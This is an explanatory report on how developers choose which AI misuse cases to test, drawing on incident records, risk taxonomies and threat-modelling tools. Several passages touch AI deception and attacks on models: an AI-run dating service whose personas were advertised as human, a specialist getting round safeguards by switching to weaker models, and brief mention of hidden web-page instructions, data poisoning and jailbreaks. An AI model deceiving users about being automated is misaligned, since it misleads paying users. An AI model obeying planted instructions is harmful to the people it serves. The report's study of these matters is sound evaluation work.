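Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and other parts of Google collected 191 cases of misuse that the media had reported between January 2023 and March 2024. They used a "social listening" tool that gathers material from millions of sources, and also searched news sites and blogs by hand. Two of them reviewed each report, settled disagreements by discussion, and revised the categories as new patterns appeared.

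For each case, they coded what the person wanted and the tactic, their term for how the person used or attacked the model. A case could involve several tactics.

| Goal | Share | Most frequent tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulating opinion | 26.5% | Impersonation; falsified evidence |
| Monetisation and profit | 20.5% | Mass-produced content; sexual images made without consent |
| Scams and fraud | 18.1% | Impersonation; mass-produced content |
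| Research | 14.9% | Attacks on the models themselves |
| Harassment | 6.4% | Sexual images made without consent |
| Reaching a larger audience | 3.6% | Copying others' work |
| Terrorism and extremism | 1.6% | Fake personas |
| Cyberattacks | 1.2% | Automation of tasks |
| Other or unclear | 7.2% | Various |

The numbers in Marchal and colleagues' table add up to 249, so these percentages are shares of tactics, not shares of cases as the paper describes them. A scam that combined three tactics would count three times.

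In nearly nine out of ten cases, people exploited what the models were designed to do, such as producing a realistic voice. In the rest, they attacked the models themselves, for example by tricking them into ignoring their instructions. Almost all of these attacks were research demonstrations, and Marchal and colleagues found only two in the real world. One of their examples of mass-produced content, the AI-written letters to US state legislators that Goldstein and Sastry discuss, also came from an academic experiment. A developer using the data to learn what offenders do should exclude these demonstrations and experiments.

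The detail within the categories is more useful for choosing tests than the totals. Impersonation was the most common tactic, and it nearly always involved audio or video. It made up almost half of the tactics in scams. That would justify making voice cloning a high priority for a model that produces speech, and a much lower one for a model that produces only text.

The researchers also found uses that broke no rules. People flooded online shops with low-quality AI-written books, and campaign staff made flattering synthetic images of their candidates without disclosing it. A developer that bases its list of uses to test on its own usage policy would miss these.

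The data stop in March 2024, when the tools were far weaker, so they are best treated as a historical record. Later records suggest that some of the same abuses grew. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children from three databases. Malicious use rose sharply from the early 2020s and accelerated between 2023 and 2025, which is consistent with the growing visibility of sexual deepfakes, grooming and exploitative impersonation.

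### Turning an incident into a test

An incident describes one event, and a test has to cover other people who might attempt something similar. In one case that Marchal and colleagues collected, a finance worker transferred $25 million after scammers used AI to impersonate several colleagues on a video call. A developer could turn this into a test in four steps:

1. Analysts code the incident by application, actor and frequency, the factors that Goldstein and Sastry recommend. The application is impersonating colleagues to obtain a payment, and the actor is a group of fraudsters willing to prepare for one large theft. To estimate frequency, the analysts need to look for similar cases.
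2. They generalise from the incident to a class of task. "Impersonating this company's executives" is too narrow, while "fraud" is too broad. "Impersonating a known colleague on a call well enough to get a payment approved" keeps the features that made the crime work.
3. They identify what the model contributed. As in the scam calls to grandparents, the bottleneck was imitating particular people, so this is the capability to test.
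4. They write the evaluation. Volunteers consent to being imitated, their colleagues judge which calls are genuine, and the testers decide in advance what error rate would be worrying. Repeating the exercise with older tools gives the marginal risk.

Estimating how often a misuse happens requires a precise question. Mengesha and colleagues propose the form "Among [subjects] that [have some exposure], how many [harmful events] per [period]?" For the finance case, analysts might ask how many employees who approve payments by video call send money to an impostor each year. They probably couldn't find the answer, but writing the question would keep them from confusing that crime with impostor calls to grandparents. Frequency can also change the judgement. Goldstein and Sastry observe that one terrorist asking a model about a weapon once is a different problem from dozens of groups asking routinely.

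The second step can fail when the harm lies outside any single exchange. Anthropic found that a China-based studio had built more than 20 dating apps, advertised the service as fully human, and used Claude to run most of the profiles. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 artificial personas talked to at least 25,000 people, who paid for credits to keep talking. Claude's instructions looked like those for ordinary role-play. Testing a model on one flirtatious exchange would show only that it can flirt. A better test might check whether the model denies being automated when a paying user sincerely asks.

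### Anthropic's cases from 2026

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company groups it into seven areas: hacking, covert attempts to sway opinion, surveillance, fraud, misuse of biology, work on conventional weapons, and distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases it had found and states that they are not typical misuse. Testers can therefore use the cases to add entries to a test list, but not to judge which entries are common.

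The choice of areas also reflects the company's commercial interests. Anthropic argues that unauthorised distillation spreads dangerous capabilities without the original model's safeguards. Distillation also helps competitors copy Anthropic's product, so the company would have a reason to act against it even if it posed no risk to the public.

Anthropic has added conventional weapons development as a category since the previous report in November 2025, and describes six cases in China, Russia and Yemen. In four, people used Claude to develop software for weapons or targeting, and in the other two they used it for procurement or intelligence gathering. Alongside the report, the company developed new evaluations of how well models can locate people from fragmentary information and do weapons engineering. Developers rarely describe recorded misuse and new tests for the same kind of harm together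 in public.

The biology cases are more useful for deciding which threat actors to test for. Anthropic had aimed its safeguards on older models mostly at novices trying to recreate known biological weapons, but the users in its five cases were working scientists, some in state-supported programmes. They used Claude for study design, data analysis, grant applications and computational work on toxins.

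In one case, Anthropic's safeguards blocked the most sensitive requests on its stronger models, and the researcher worked for weeks with its weakest ones, whose help Anthropic judged to be mainly clerical. In another case, a user produced a complete grant application with a much stronger model in about an hour. The safeguards blocked little of the work on the two toxin projects because they were meant to keep novices away from known weapons, and these users were specialists studying new compounds. A test that measured only what a novice gained would also have missed this kind of work.

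These cases also suggest that people who study recorded misuse may still have to guess at intentions. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists meant harm, and the same work could contribute to a vaccine or medicine. In assessing the cases, the company relied partly on context, such as a military institute's involvement, attempts to hide the user's location, or an instruction to keep descriptions vague. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* quotes Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, calling the situation "incredibly nuanced". In a separate 30-day search, Anthropic found roughly 35 research efforts connected with what it calls adversarial state institutions, most of them ordinary civilian science.

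The cases are good evidence that specialists seek help from these models and will evade restrictions to get it, but much weaker evidence that anyone was building a weapon. A developer can still reasonably add trained scientists to its list of actors, because the test would measure the help they can get from the model, whatever their motives.

### Reasoning from earlier technologies

A new capability has no record of misuse, but developers can look at what people did with a comparable older technology. The comparison is most reliable when the same kind of actor faces the same bottleneck and would gain the same thing by overcoming it.

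*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) draws on the misuse of image generators to understand the misuse of video generators. Stable Diffusion, an openly available image model, was released in 2022, and within months online communities had formed to make sexual images of people without their consent. In September 2023, the websites of 34 providers of such images drew more than 24 million unique visitors. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. These counts depend on how many people notice and report abuse, so they don't measure its growth exactly, but the increase is too large to dismiss easily.

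Misuse of video closely resembles misuse of still images, because the same people want the same kind of material. Faking a convincing photograph or film of a particular person used to take skill and time. A developer about to release a video model therefore has good reason to test for this use before anyone reports it.

Email spam is a less reliable guide to AI-written phishing. The senders and their aims may be the same, but spam spread because sending another message cost almost nothing, whereas a language model mainly reduces the work of writing something persuasive to a particular victim. Spam's history suggests that fraudsters will be interested in using language models, but a test based on it might measure how many messages a model can write when it should measure how well each one fits its target.

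Cronin's *Power to the People* (2020) traces how dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle spread, and argues that violent groups favour cheap, simple, easily obtained tools over the newest technology. This is a reason to test what an unskilled person can do with a model's ordinary interface, as well as what an expert can do with custom software.

But a group may also try something difficult and fail for reasons that a model could change. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews with former members of the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995. The sect had money and trained scientists, yet its biological weapons programme failed, partly because its members lacked practical experience. Testing whether a model can replace that experience would match the sect's bottleneck more closely than testing whether it can recite published facts, which the sect could already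 get.

Criminals often fit a new tool into work they already do. Anthropic's cyber cases include suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. Opportunistic hackers scanned for weaknesses and resold access long before they had AI. Claude helped these operators understand unfamiliar computer systems and extract data faster. Someone who knew which part of the older business took the most labour could have predicted this use fairly well.

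### Objections to starting from evidence

Undetected cases may differ from detected ones. Anthropic observes that users who show malicious intent openly are often unsophisticated, since capable actors disguise their purpose. A list based on caught offenders could therefore overrepresent careless ones. Goldstein and Sastry cite research on cyberattack records which found that a larger public dataset can still mislead if the secret cases differ systematically from the public ones.

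Developers can reduce the problem by using sources that miss different things. A forum investigator may find people who use downloaded models, and a hosting company may find people who never talk about their methods online. Mengesha and colleagues treat the number of recorded incidents as a minimum for the true amount of harm. Because records can miss misuse, a lack of recorded cases is a poor reason to remove a use from a test list, though one well-documented case is enough to add one.

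Databases also depend on what the press reports. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that their data may miss hidden uses, such as disguising malicious code, because journalists favour sensational stories and visible events. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* notes that visible and alarming harms to children reach the public record more easily than slow ones such as emotional dependency. Mengesha and colleagues add that news-based databases favour events reported in English. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions that embarrassment and fear of further harm can keep people and institutions from reporting fraud or abuse.

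Mengesha and colleagues reply that trends are more dependable than totals, because a constant bias cancels out when analysts compare two periods. But the bias may not be constant, because press interest in AI has changed. They therefore estimate exposure, the number of opportunities for harm, separately. In their self-harm study, harmful chatbot responses in the US rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while relevant conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million. Harmful responses therefore fell from about 60% of relevant conversations to a third.

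This method works badly for deliberate misuse, as its inventors admit, because attackers hide their activity and most failed attempts go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends for cyberattacks or deepfake scams. They could classify the trend for voice-clone fraud only by substituting a rough measure of the whole population at risk for the number of people fraudsters had targeted. For these crimes, developers can learn from incident records that a method exists and how it works, but not yet how fast it is spreading.

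The hardest objection to answer is that misuse of past models may not predict much about misuse of stronger ones. In Marchal and colleagues' data from 2023 and early 2024, only 3 of the 249 tactics were cyberattacks. Google's threat analysts reported in January 2025 that government-backed hackers were using its Gemini model to work faster, without developing novel capabilities. By September 2026, Anthropic was describing individuals who had sustained campaigns against several victims, which would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. These sources count different things, so we can't calculate a growth rate from them. But a developer that had divided its testing budget in proportion to Marchal and colleagues' figures would have spent almost nothing on cyberattacks just before they became a major concern.

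Records of past misuse can remain useful after the model involved is obsolete, because people's aims change more slowly than their tools. Marchal and colleagues point out that impersonation scams, forgery and fake personas are all older than generative AI. A record can show who wants to do harm and what stopped them from doing more, so testers can check whether a new model removes that obstacle. If an old case failed because a cloned voice could not keep up a conversation, they should test live conversation in the next model without waiting for someone to succeed. Developers have to rely on other sources for harms that nobody has yet attempted.

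## Working down from risk taxonomies

Specialists tend to name harms in their own fields, and incident records contain only attempted misuse that someone else noticed. A developer that works through a risk taxonomy has to consider every category in it, including those its advisers don't study and journalists haven't covered.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) recommends a risk taxonomy as a checklist for design reviews. The taxonomy includes unlawful surveillance and sexual images made without consent, which get less emphasis in companies' safety frameworks. A team using the checklist could still decide not to test for either, but it would have to do so deliberately, and outsiders could ask for its reasons.

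A shared taxonomy also makes it easier to compare developers. Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" can mean preventing a model from leaking its training data or protecting citizens from government surveillance. Two developers could therefore both report good results on privacy after testing different things. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, reduces this problem by grading chat systems on the same hazard categories in its AILuminate benchmark.

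### How the main taxonomies were built

Weidinger and colleagues developed an influential taxonomy in 2021 and 2022, using published research and workshops. The 2022 version divides the risks of language models into six areas: discrimination, hate speech and exclusion; information hazards; misinformation; malicious uses; harms from human-computer interaction; and environmental and socioeconomic harms. Only the malicious uses area specifically covers people who set out to do harm.

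The MIT AI Risk Repository combines taxonomies published by others. In April 2024 Slattery and colleagues searched an academic index and seven preprint servers, then followed up references and asked experts what the search had missed. They found 17,288 records and kept the 43 documents that met their criteria. Later recommendations brought the total to 74 by December 2025. They copied 1,725 risks from these documents, keeping the original wording as far as they could.

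To sort the risks, they began with Weidinger and colleagues' six areas and tried to place each risk in one. When risks did not fit, they changed the categories and tried again. The most common misfits concerned failures of AI systems, attacks on AI systems, and competition or weak governance. Slattery and colleagues ended with seven domains and 24 subdomains. Three subdomains cover malicious actors:

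- disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale
- cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm
- fraud, scams and targeted manipulation

They also classified the risks by whether a human or an AI system caused them, whether the outcome was intended, and whether the risk arose before or after release. Someone listing misuses can use these labels to pick out the harms that people cause on purpose with a released model. This excludes most of the risks, because only 35% were intentional.

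Many of the 1,725 entries describe the same harm in different words. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), the first release, in August 2024, had about 770 entries. The number has more than doubled because the team added more frameworks, so the growth doesn't show that people have discovered twice as many ways to misuse AI.

The AIR 2024 taxonomy draws on government regulations and companies' own policies. Its categories include self-harm, violence and extremism, and sexual content. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) describes AIR-Bench, a benchmark built on the taxonomy, as testing models against the concerns of different jurisdictions. Such a taxonomy is useful for checking compliance, but like a list based on a single company's usage policy, it probably leaves out uses that nobody has yet prohibited.

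AILuminate has twelve hazard categories, including violent crimes, non-violent crimes, child sexual exploitation, and suicide and self-harm. In *AILuminate*, Ghosh, Frase and colleagues (2025) describe an open development process with participants from several fields. According to the AI Alliance's description of version 1.1, the taxonomy focuses on activities that are usually illegal. Version 1.0 has more than 24,000 test prompts, half of them public for practice and half private, according to MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI*. Keeping half private makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the questions used to test it.

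These taxonomies group the same crimes differently. The MIT taxonomy separates fraud from cyberattacks but puts cyberattacks in the same subdomain as CBRN weapons. AILuminate 1.1 puts fraud and hacking together under non-violent crimes, according to the *Hazard reference* published by Akka, a software company. Bengio and colleagues discuss cyberattacks in one section and biological and chemical risks in another. A reader who sees a good grade for "non-violent crimes" can't tell whether the model resisted requests for help with hacking, fraud or both. Comparing results from different taxonomies requires looking at the specific uses under each heading.

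### From "fraud" to three tests

Working down from a category to something testable takes four steps:

1. The team chooses a category.
2. It splits the category by actor, task, target and medium, where the medium is the channel or format that carries the harm, such as a telephone call.
3. It stops splitting when a tester could say what success would look like for the threat actor. Computer scientists call the end points of a branching structure leaves.
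4. It marks each leaf as tested, partly tested or untested.

Suppose a developer starts from the MIT subdomain for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The developer first narrows this to fraud for money, then splits it by task: imitating someone the victim knows, imitating a business the victim deals with, or inventing something to sell.

"Imitating someone the victim knows" is still too broad to test, because a tester wouldn't know whether to write an email or imitate a voice, or whom to fool. Specifying the actor, target and medium answers these questions. The table gives one leaf for each task.

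| Actor | Task | Target | Medium | What success looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster with no technical training | Imitating a relative | Retired people | Live telephone call | Listeners accept the clone as readily as the real speaker |
| A small criminal group | Imitating a regular supplier | Accounts staff | Email with an invoice | Staff in an agreed exercise approve false invoices as often as genuine ones |
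| A lone fraudster writing in a second language | Advertising a flat that doesn't exist | Students looking for housing | Web page with photographs | Student volunteers can't pick out the invented adverts |

The team then compares the leaves with its existing tests. If it has just played recorded clips to listeners, the first leaf is only partly tested, because the scam depends on a conversation. A benchmark of deceptive emails would cover the writing in the second leaf but not the invoice. The third leaf might have no test.

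The team should split a category further only when doing so would change the test. Splitting by the caller's accent might, if the model imitates some accents much better than others, but splitting by the victim's bank probably wouldn't.

### More leaves than tests

Even a modest set of options produces a long list. With four actors, six tasks, five targets and four media, fraud alone has

4 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 480 leaves.

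Many of the 480 combinations make no sense or nearly repeat another. If the team discards nine in ten, 48 remain. At six uplift trials a year, it would need eight years to test them all, and 24 years if each of the MIT taxonomy's three misuse subdomains produced 48. Each new capability adds more combinations. If the next model can also hold a live video call, the number of media rises from four to five, and the original 480 combinations become 600.

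Supporters of taxonomies can reply that a team doesn't need a separate trial for every leaf, because it can group leaves that share a limiting capability and test that capability once. For example, a test of whether a model can imitate a particular person in live conversation is relevant to calls to a grandparent, an accounts department or a bank. The test is less informative where the targets differ, since a bank employee may have been trained to spot impostors, but grouping could cut the work considerably.

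### How much existing benchmarks cover

A taxonomy can also help researchers find gaps in existing tests. Prandi and colleagues used the EU's Code of Practice this way. The Code accompanies the EU AI Act and sets out how developers of the most capable models should manage severe risks. They took 13 capabilities (things a model can do) and nine propensities (things it tends to do) from the Code and checked which of them popular benchmarks cover.

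Prandi and colleagues collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, most of which test knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness or social bias. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions with the capabilities and propensities each one tested. The researchers then compared three language models' labels with the experts' labels. They chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose labels matched the experts' most closely, to label every question. Its kappa scores, which measure agreement beyond chance and have a maximum of 1, were 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

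| Category in the Code | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (present false information as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |

The choice of benchmarks explains part of this imbalance. Prandi and colleagues surveyed the benchmarks that five large developers reported using and found that OpenAI and Anthropic both used SecureBio. They left it out of the six, although its name suggests that it would have raised the CBRN count. They also left out confidential evaluations. They accept that companies commission these but argue that they don't provide standardised, public evidence of compliance. That is a fair complaint about transparency, but the 17 questions are still poor evidence of how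 much CBRN testing developers do.

Prandi and colleagues then grouped the labels under the Code's four main risks. "Harmful manipulation" appeared to have 88.2% coverage, compared with 0.8% for cyberattacks, 1.7% for CBRN and 0.4% for loss of control. But the manipulation figure combines 171,846 labels, of which only 642, or about 0.4%, concern manipulating, persuading or deceiving people. Most of the others concern hallucination and bias. Many of the hallucination labels come from exam-style questions, where a wrong factual answer counts as a hallucination. The 88.2% figure is also unreliable because a single question can have several labels.

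Prandi and colleagues conclude that the industry is well equipped to measure risks from misinformation and stereotyping. But the questions used to measure these risks, however many there are, provide very little evidence about whether a model could help run an influence campaign. The CBRN figure has the same problem, since only 17 of its 3,396 labels are for CBRN capabilities.

Later work has found or assembled tests for more of the categories. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, selected 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks and used them to score 18 models on the Code's four risks. Reversing the direction of the drilling-down procedure, they used the MIT repository to link each benchmark to specific harms, and then linked the harms to the four risks. They added the middle layer of harms because legal categories are broad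 and benchmarks usually measure narrow behaviour.

Emmerson and colleagues show that public tests exist for all four risks but don't measure how well those tests cover each risk. They chose the benchmarks that seemed to give the clearest evidence for each risk, so every risk was bound to have at least one. They acknowledge that coverage is uneven and that some harms may be weakly represented or absent.

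They also found that testing only one version of an item can be misleading. They reworded each item and placed it in a simulated workplace or other realistic setting, then compared a model's average safety score with its score when only the worst response to each item counted. The worst-case score was 14 to 37 points lower. A developer that marks a leaf as tested after trying one phrasing may therefore be overconfident.

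*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compares 40 benchmarks for agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps). Most risk categories now have at least one benchmark devoted mainly to them, and nine benchmarks focus mainly on the safety of several agents working together. But counting benchmarks per category would not reveal that none of them tests whether an agent loses its safety instructions when it summarises earlier material to save space.

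### When a full table looks like full coverage

Critics of taxonomies worry that readers will take a filled category to mean that developers have dealt with the risk. There is some evidence for this. Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore their results online, and 20 reported understanding what the score represented, but only 10 reported understanding what it did not represent. This was a small convenience sample, but the participants had a dashboard designed to make its assumptions visible, which is more help than readers of an ordinary company report usually get.

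Defenders of taxonomies can reply that gaps are even harder to see in a list without categories. Prandi and colleagues could find the shortage of cyber questions only because they had a category for them. To make gaps easier to see, a team can replace the tick in each cell with the leaf, the name of the test and what the test leaves out, so that a reader sees "deceptive emails, English only". Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 72 documented their blind spots.

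### Categories inherited from the literature

A taxonomy built from published work covers only the risks its sources describe. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that starting from an existing framework imposes a particular perspective. They excluded documents that were not in English or that dealt with only one category of risk. The second criterion would have excluded a detailed catalogue of fraud methods, which might be exactly what someone needs to divide "fraud" into specific misuses. Slattery and colleagues recommend specialised taxonomies to people working in narrow fields.

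Benchmarks can have the same blind spots. Yu and colleagues classified 170 of the 210 benchmarks in their study as testing only for known risks with predetermined triggers. They classified another 33 as testing for new forms of risks that researchers already partly understood, and just two as testing for entirely unforeseen risks.

Combining many sources helps to some extent. The frameworks in the MIT repository covered an average of eight of its 24 subdomains, and the broadest covered 20, so a developer that adopted any single framework would have missed categories found in others. The repository's maintainers also accept public suggestions, and two of the nine frameworks they added in December 2025 came from analyses of recorded incidents. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) describes a tool that displays published risks and incidents side by side for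 each subdomain, so users can see which subdomains have many incidents but little research.

None of this guarantees a new idea. Goldstein and Sastry's false air-traffic controller would fit within "cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm", but reading that phrase is unlikely to make anyone think of it. The splitting step is more promising, because a team that goes through every medium that can carry a voice will eventually come to radio, and may then ask who relies on it. The list of media must be fairly complete for this to work, but it is much easier to draw up than a list of crimes.

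### Unequal leaves

A tree diagram gives every leaf the same space, although some misuses are far more common or more harmful than others. Yu and colleagues illustrate the difference in frequency using WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They looked up how often people's queries fell into four AIR 2024 categories:

| Category | Share of queries |
|---|---|
| Sexual content | 5.93% |
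| Violence and extremism | 0.79% |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.14% |
| Self-harm | 0.05% |

Queries about sexual content were more than a hundred times as common as queries about self-harm. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a category's prevalence by the share of requests in that category that the model does not refuse, which gives a rough estimate of how often the model would produce the content. A developer could use this estimate to decide which everyday harms to test first. The estimate would be a bad guide to rare and severe harms, because one person who gets real help with a weapon could do more damage than thousands of people who get offensive text.

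The taxonomies are little help in judging severity. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe the risks they listed were. Of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguished between degrees of harm, and 14 of those gave a principled justification for the distinctions.

Defenders of taxonomies see this as a reason to add weights, such as the severity ratings from MIT's Delphi panel. But those ratings would give all three types of fraud the same weight, so a team would still have to judge whether invoice fraud matters more than a fake listing for a flat.

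### Uses that cross categories

Many schemes combine several kinds of misuse. A criminal group might use a model to break into a company, search the stolen files for embarrassing material, and write a blackmail message. In the MIT taxonomy, the break-in belongs under cyberattacks and the blackmail under fraud. A developer could test both and still not learn whether the model can find the most damaging document among thousands, which may take the group longer than any other step.

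Assigning each risk to a single category makes such combinations harder to see. Slattery and colleagues placed each risk that spanned several subdomains in the one that fitted best. Michaels and colleagues acknowledge that each case in the incident data also has only one domain, though many belong in several.

A team can work around this by giving a leaf more than one label, or by checking pairs of categories for uses that combine them. The three misuse subdomains make only three pairs, which a team could discuss in an afternoon. But a scheme may also draw on categories outside the misuse domain, such as the loss of privacy when a model infers personal details about a victim, and all 24 subdomains make 276 pairs. Because the blackmail scheme has three stages, even checking every pair might miss the middle one. A team is more likely to find that stage by following the criminals' work from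 beginning to end.

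## Reasoning from the attacker: threat modelling

Threat modelling means tracing an attacker's work from start to finish and looking for the points where a model would change the outcome. People who favour it as a starting point argue that a test matters only if it measures a step that currently holds real attackers back. In the scam call to a grandparent, that step is imitating the grandchild rather than writing the script.

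The choice of attacker therefore affects the choice of test. Gekker and colleagues give the example of a decision-maker who fears that an AI system could help software developers without security training attack critical infrastructure. If these developers already work at the site, they can program and they know the network. Testing the system's general programming, or its ability to research the site from outside, would measure help they don't need. They are more likely to get stuck moving from one machine to others on the network, so Gekker and colleagues choose to test that capability. They suggest setting the threshold at doing it without standard security software detecting it. For an attacker with no inside knowledge, research on the site might have been a better test.

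### Tools from computer security

Security engineers developed the main tools for threat modelling before today's language models existed. The tools start from different points, so they are useful for different parts of the job.

| Tool | Starting point | What it gives someone choosing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Attack tree | The attacker's goal | The steps towards the goal and the alternatives at each one |
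| STRIDE | A diagram of the system under threat | Weak points that a model might help someone exploit |
| Misuse cases | The functions of a product | A hostile use for each function |
| Cyber kill chain | The usual stages of a computer intrusion | Stages that no existing test covers |
| MITRE ATT&CK | Records of what attackers have done | Specific techniques to build into a test |

An attack tree, which the security specialist Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999, has the attacker's goal at the top and the steps towards it on branches below. On an AND branch, the attacker must complete every step. On an OR branch, any one of them is enough. A simple tree for the scam call might look like this:

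- Get money by posing as a relative (AND)
  - Reach someone who might pay
  - Pass as the relative (OR)
    - Speak in a cloned voice
    - Avoid speaking and send text messages
  - Receive the payment

If the steps are independent, the chance of completing an AND branch is the product of their probabilities, p₁ × p₂ × p₃. The chance of completing an OR branch with two methods is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). If a cloned voice fools 40% of people and text messages fool 30%, a fraudster who can try both would fool 1 − 0.6 × 0.7, or 58%.

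The type of branch affects what is worth testing. A new ability on an OR branch matters only if it beats the methods the attacker already has. If text messages already fooled 90% of people, adding the same cloned voice would raise the total only to 94%. A new ability on an AND branch can matter a lot, but only if the attacker can manage the other steps.

Engineers at Microsoft devised STRIDE in 1999. Its letters stand for six things that can go wrong in a computer system: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying one's actions), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one shouldn't have). A team draws a diagram of the system and considers all six for each part. To find misuses of an AI model, the team should draw a system that somebody might use the model to attack, such as a bank's procedure for approving payments by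 telephone. A team that drew an air-traffic control system would probably think of Goldstein and Sastry's false controller when it considered spoofing.

Misuse cases start from the product. Software designers commonly write use cases, which are short accounts of what a user does with each function. In 2000, Guttorm Sindre and Andreas Opdahl, two researchers in Norway, proposed also writing misuse cases, which describe hostile uses. A developer about to release a function that reads text aloud in a supplied voice could ask who would want to abuse it and how. The answers are candidates for the list of uses to test, but the method doesn't show whether the abuse would be worth anyone's effort.

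The cyber kill chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, divides an intrusion into seven stages. Attackers research the target (reconnaissance), build a harmful file or tool (weaponisation), get it to the target (delivery), make it run (exploitation), establish a lasting presence (installation), control it from a distance (command and control), and carry out their goal (actions on objectives). The US non-profit MITRE maintains a more detailed framework, ATT&CK, which lists 14 tactics (aims such as gaining initial access) and the techniques attackers have used to achieve each one.

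### Attacks on a model and attacks with one

MITRE also maintains ATLAS, which extends the structure of ATT&CK to attacks on AI systems. For example, someone might corrupt the data a model learns from, or hide instructions in a web page that the model will read. The AI system is the target of these attacks, whereas in a scam call with a cloned voice it is the attacker's tool. A developer should prepare for both, but a team that used ATLAS to choose which malicious uses to test would mostly end up testing the model's defences against such attacks.

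Tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards to get help with a crime is both an attack on the model and an early step in misusing it. Developers can separately measure how well the safeguards hold and what the model could do for someone who got past them. For a model with downloadable weights, the second measurement matters more, because users can remove the safeguards.

### Google DeepMind's search for bottlenecks

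Testing every stage of every kind of cyberattack would be impractical. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) describe how a team at Google DeepMind narrowed the choice. They argue that the main danger is that AI will make expensive stages of an attack cheap. For example, finding an unknown flaw in software can take an expert months, which has kept some attacks out of reach for most groups. They suggest tracking these costs with a "basket" of typical attacks, much as economists track inflation with a basket of goods.

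To fill the basket, they analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries. They also used incident records from Google and its security firm Mandiant. They gave priority to attacks that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI, and chose seven:

- phishing
- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service (overwhelming a service with traffic)
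- man-in-the-middle attacks (intercepting communications)
- SQL injection (slipping commands to a website's database)
- zero-day attacks (exploiting a flaw that nobody has yet fixed)
- cross-site scripting (planting malicious code in a web page)

Rodriguez and colleagues drew up a list of likely bottlenecks from Mandiant's records, then checked it with ten of Google's offensive security experts. The experts estimated the resources needed to repeat each stage of 13 major attacks, including WannaCry and SolarWinds, assuming that a Google specialist of median skill did the work without AI. The researchers converted days of work into money using a salary of $500,000 a year. They defined a bottleneck as any stage that took at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

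| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | 9 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |

With only 13 attacks, a single case can change the averages considerably. Without SolarWinds, the share for actions on objectives falls to 11%.

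For the tests, the team obtained 50 unpublished hacking puzzles from Pattern Labs, the company where Gekker and colleagues work. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, allowed up to 30 commands per puzzle, solved 11 of the 50: both trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. It often made simple errors in its commands or kept trying small variations of a generic strategy. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that it could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that AI at the time mainly helped them work faster and at larger scale.

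That conclusion is now out of date, because by September 2026 Anthropic was describing campaigns by lone individuals. The differences between skills are still instructive. The model succeeded in 40% of tests of operational security, such as evading detection, but in only about 6% of tests of exploiting flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues observe that most existing evaluations focused on exploiting flaws. A developer that followed this practice would therefore have measured one of the model's weakest skills instead of its strongest.

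The study has its own limitations. Its puzzles covered exploiting flaws, evading detection and attacking simulated networks, but apparently not deceiving a person, although phishing was one of the seven chosen attacks. The experts also estimated what it would cost a Google specialist to repeat some of the most damaging attacks in recent history, but someone extorting money from a small shop might find quite different stages difficult.

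### From 560 combinations to nine scenarios

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has tried to make the choice of scenarios itself more systematic. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a procedure with three main steps:

1. Analysts list possible actors, targets and vectors (types of attack) and combine them. For cyberattacks, they take five levels of actor from the research organisation RAND, targets from US and British lists of critical infrastructure, and vectors from Rodriguez and colleagues. This produces 560 combinations, which is what five levels of actor, the 16 sectors on the US list and seven vectors would give.
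2. They remove implausible combinations, such as an amateur attacking a well-guarded defence site, and favour those with a historical record. They keep a few novel elements for variety.
3. They choose a set that represents the different ways AI could help. It might make attackers more capable, let them do more at once, or make a previously impossible attack feasible.

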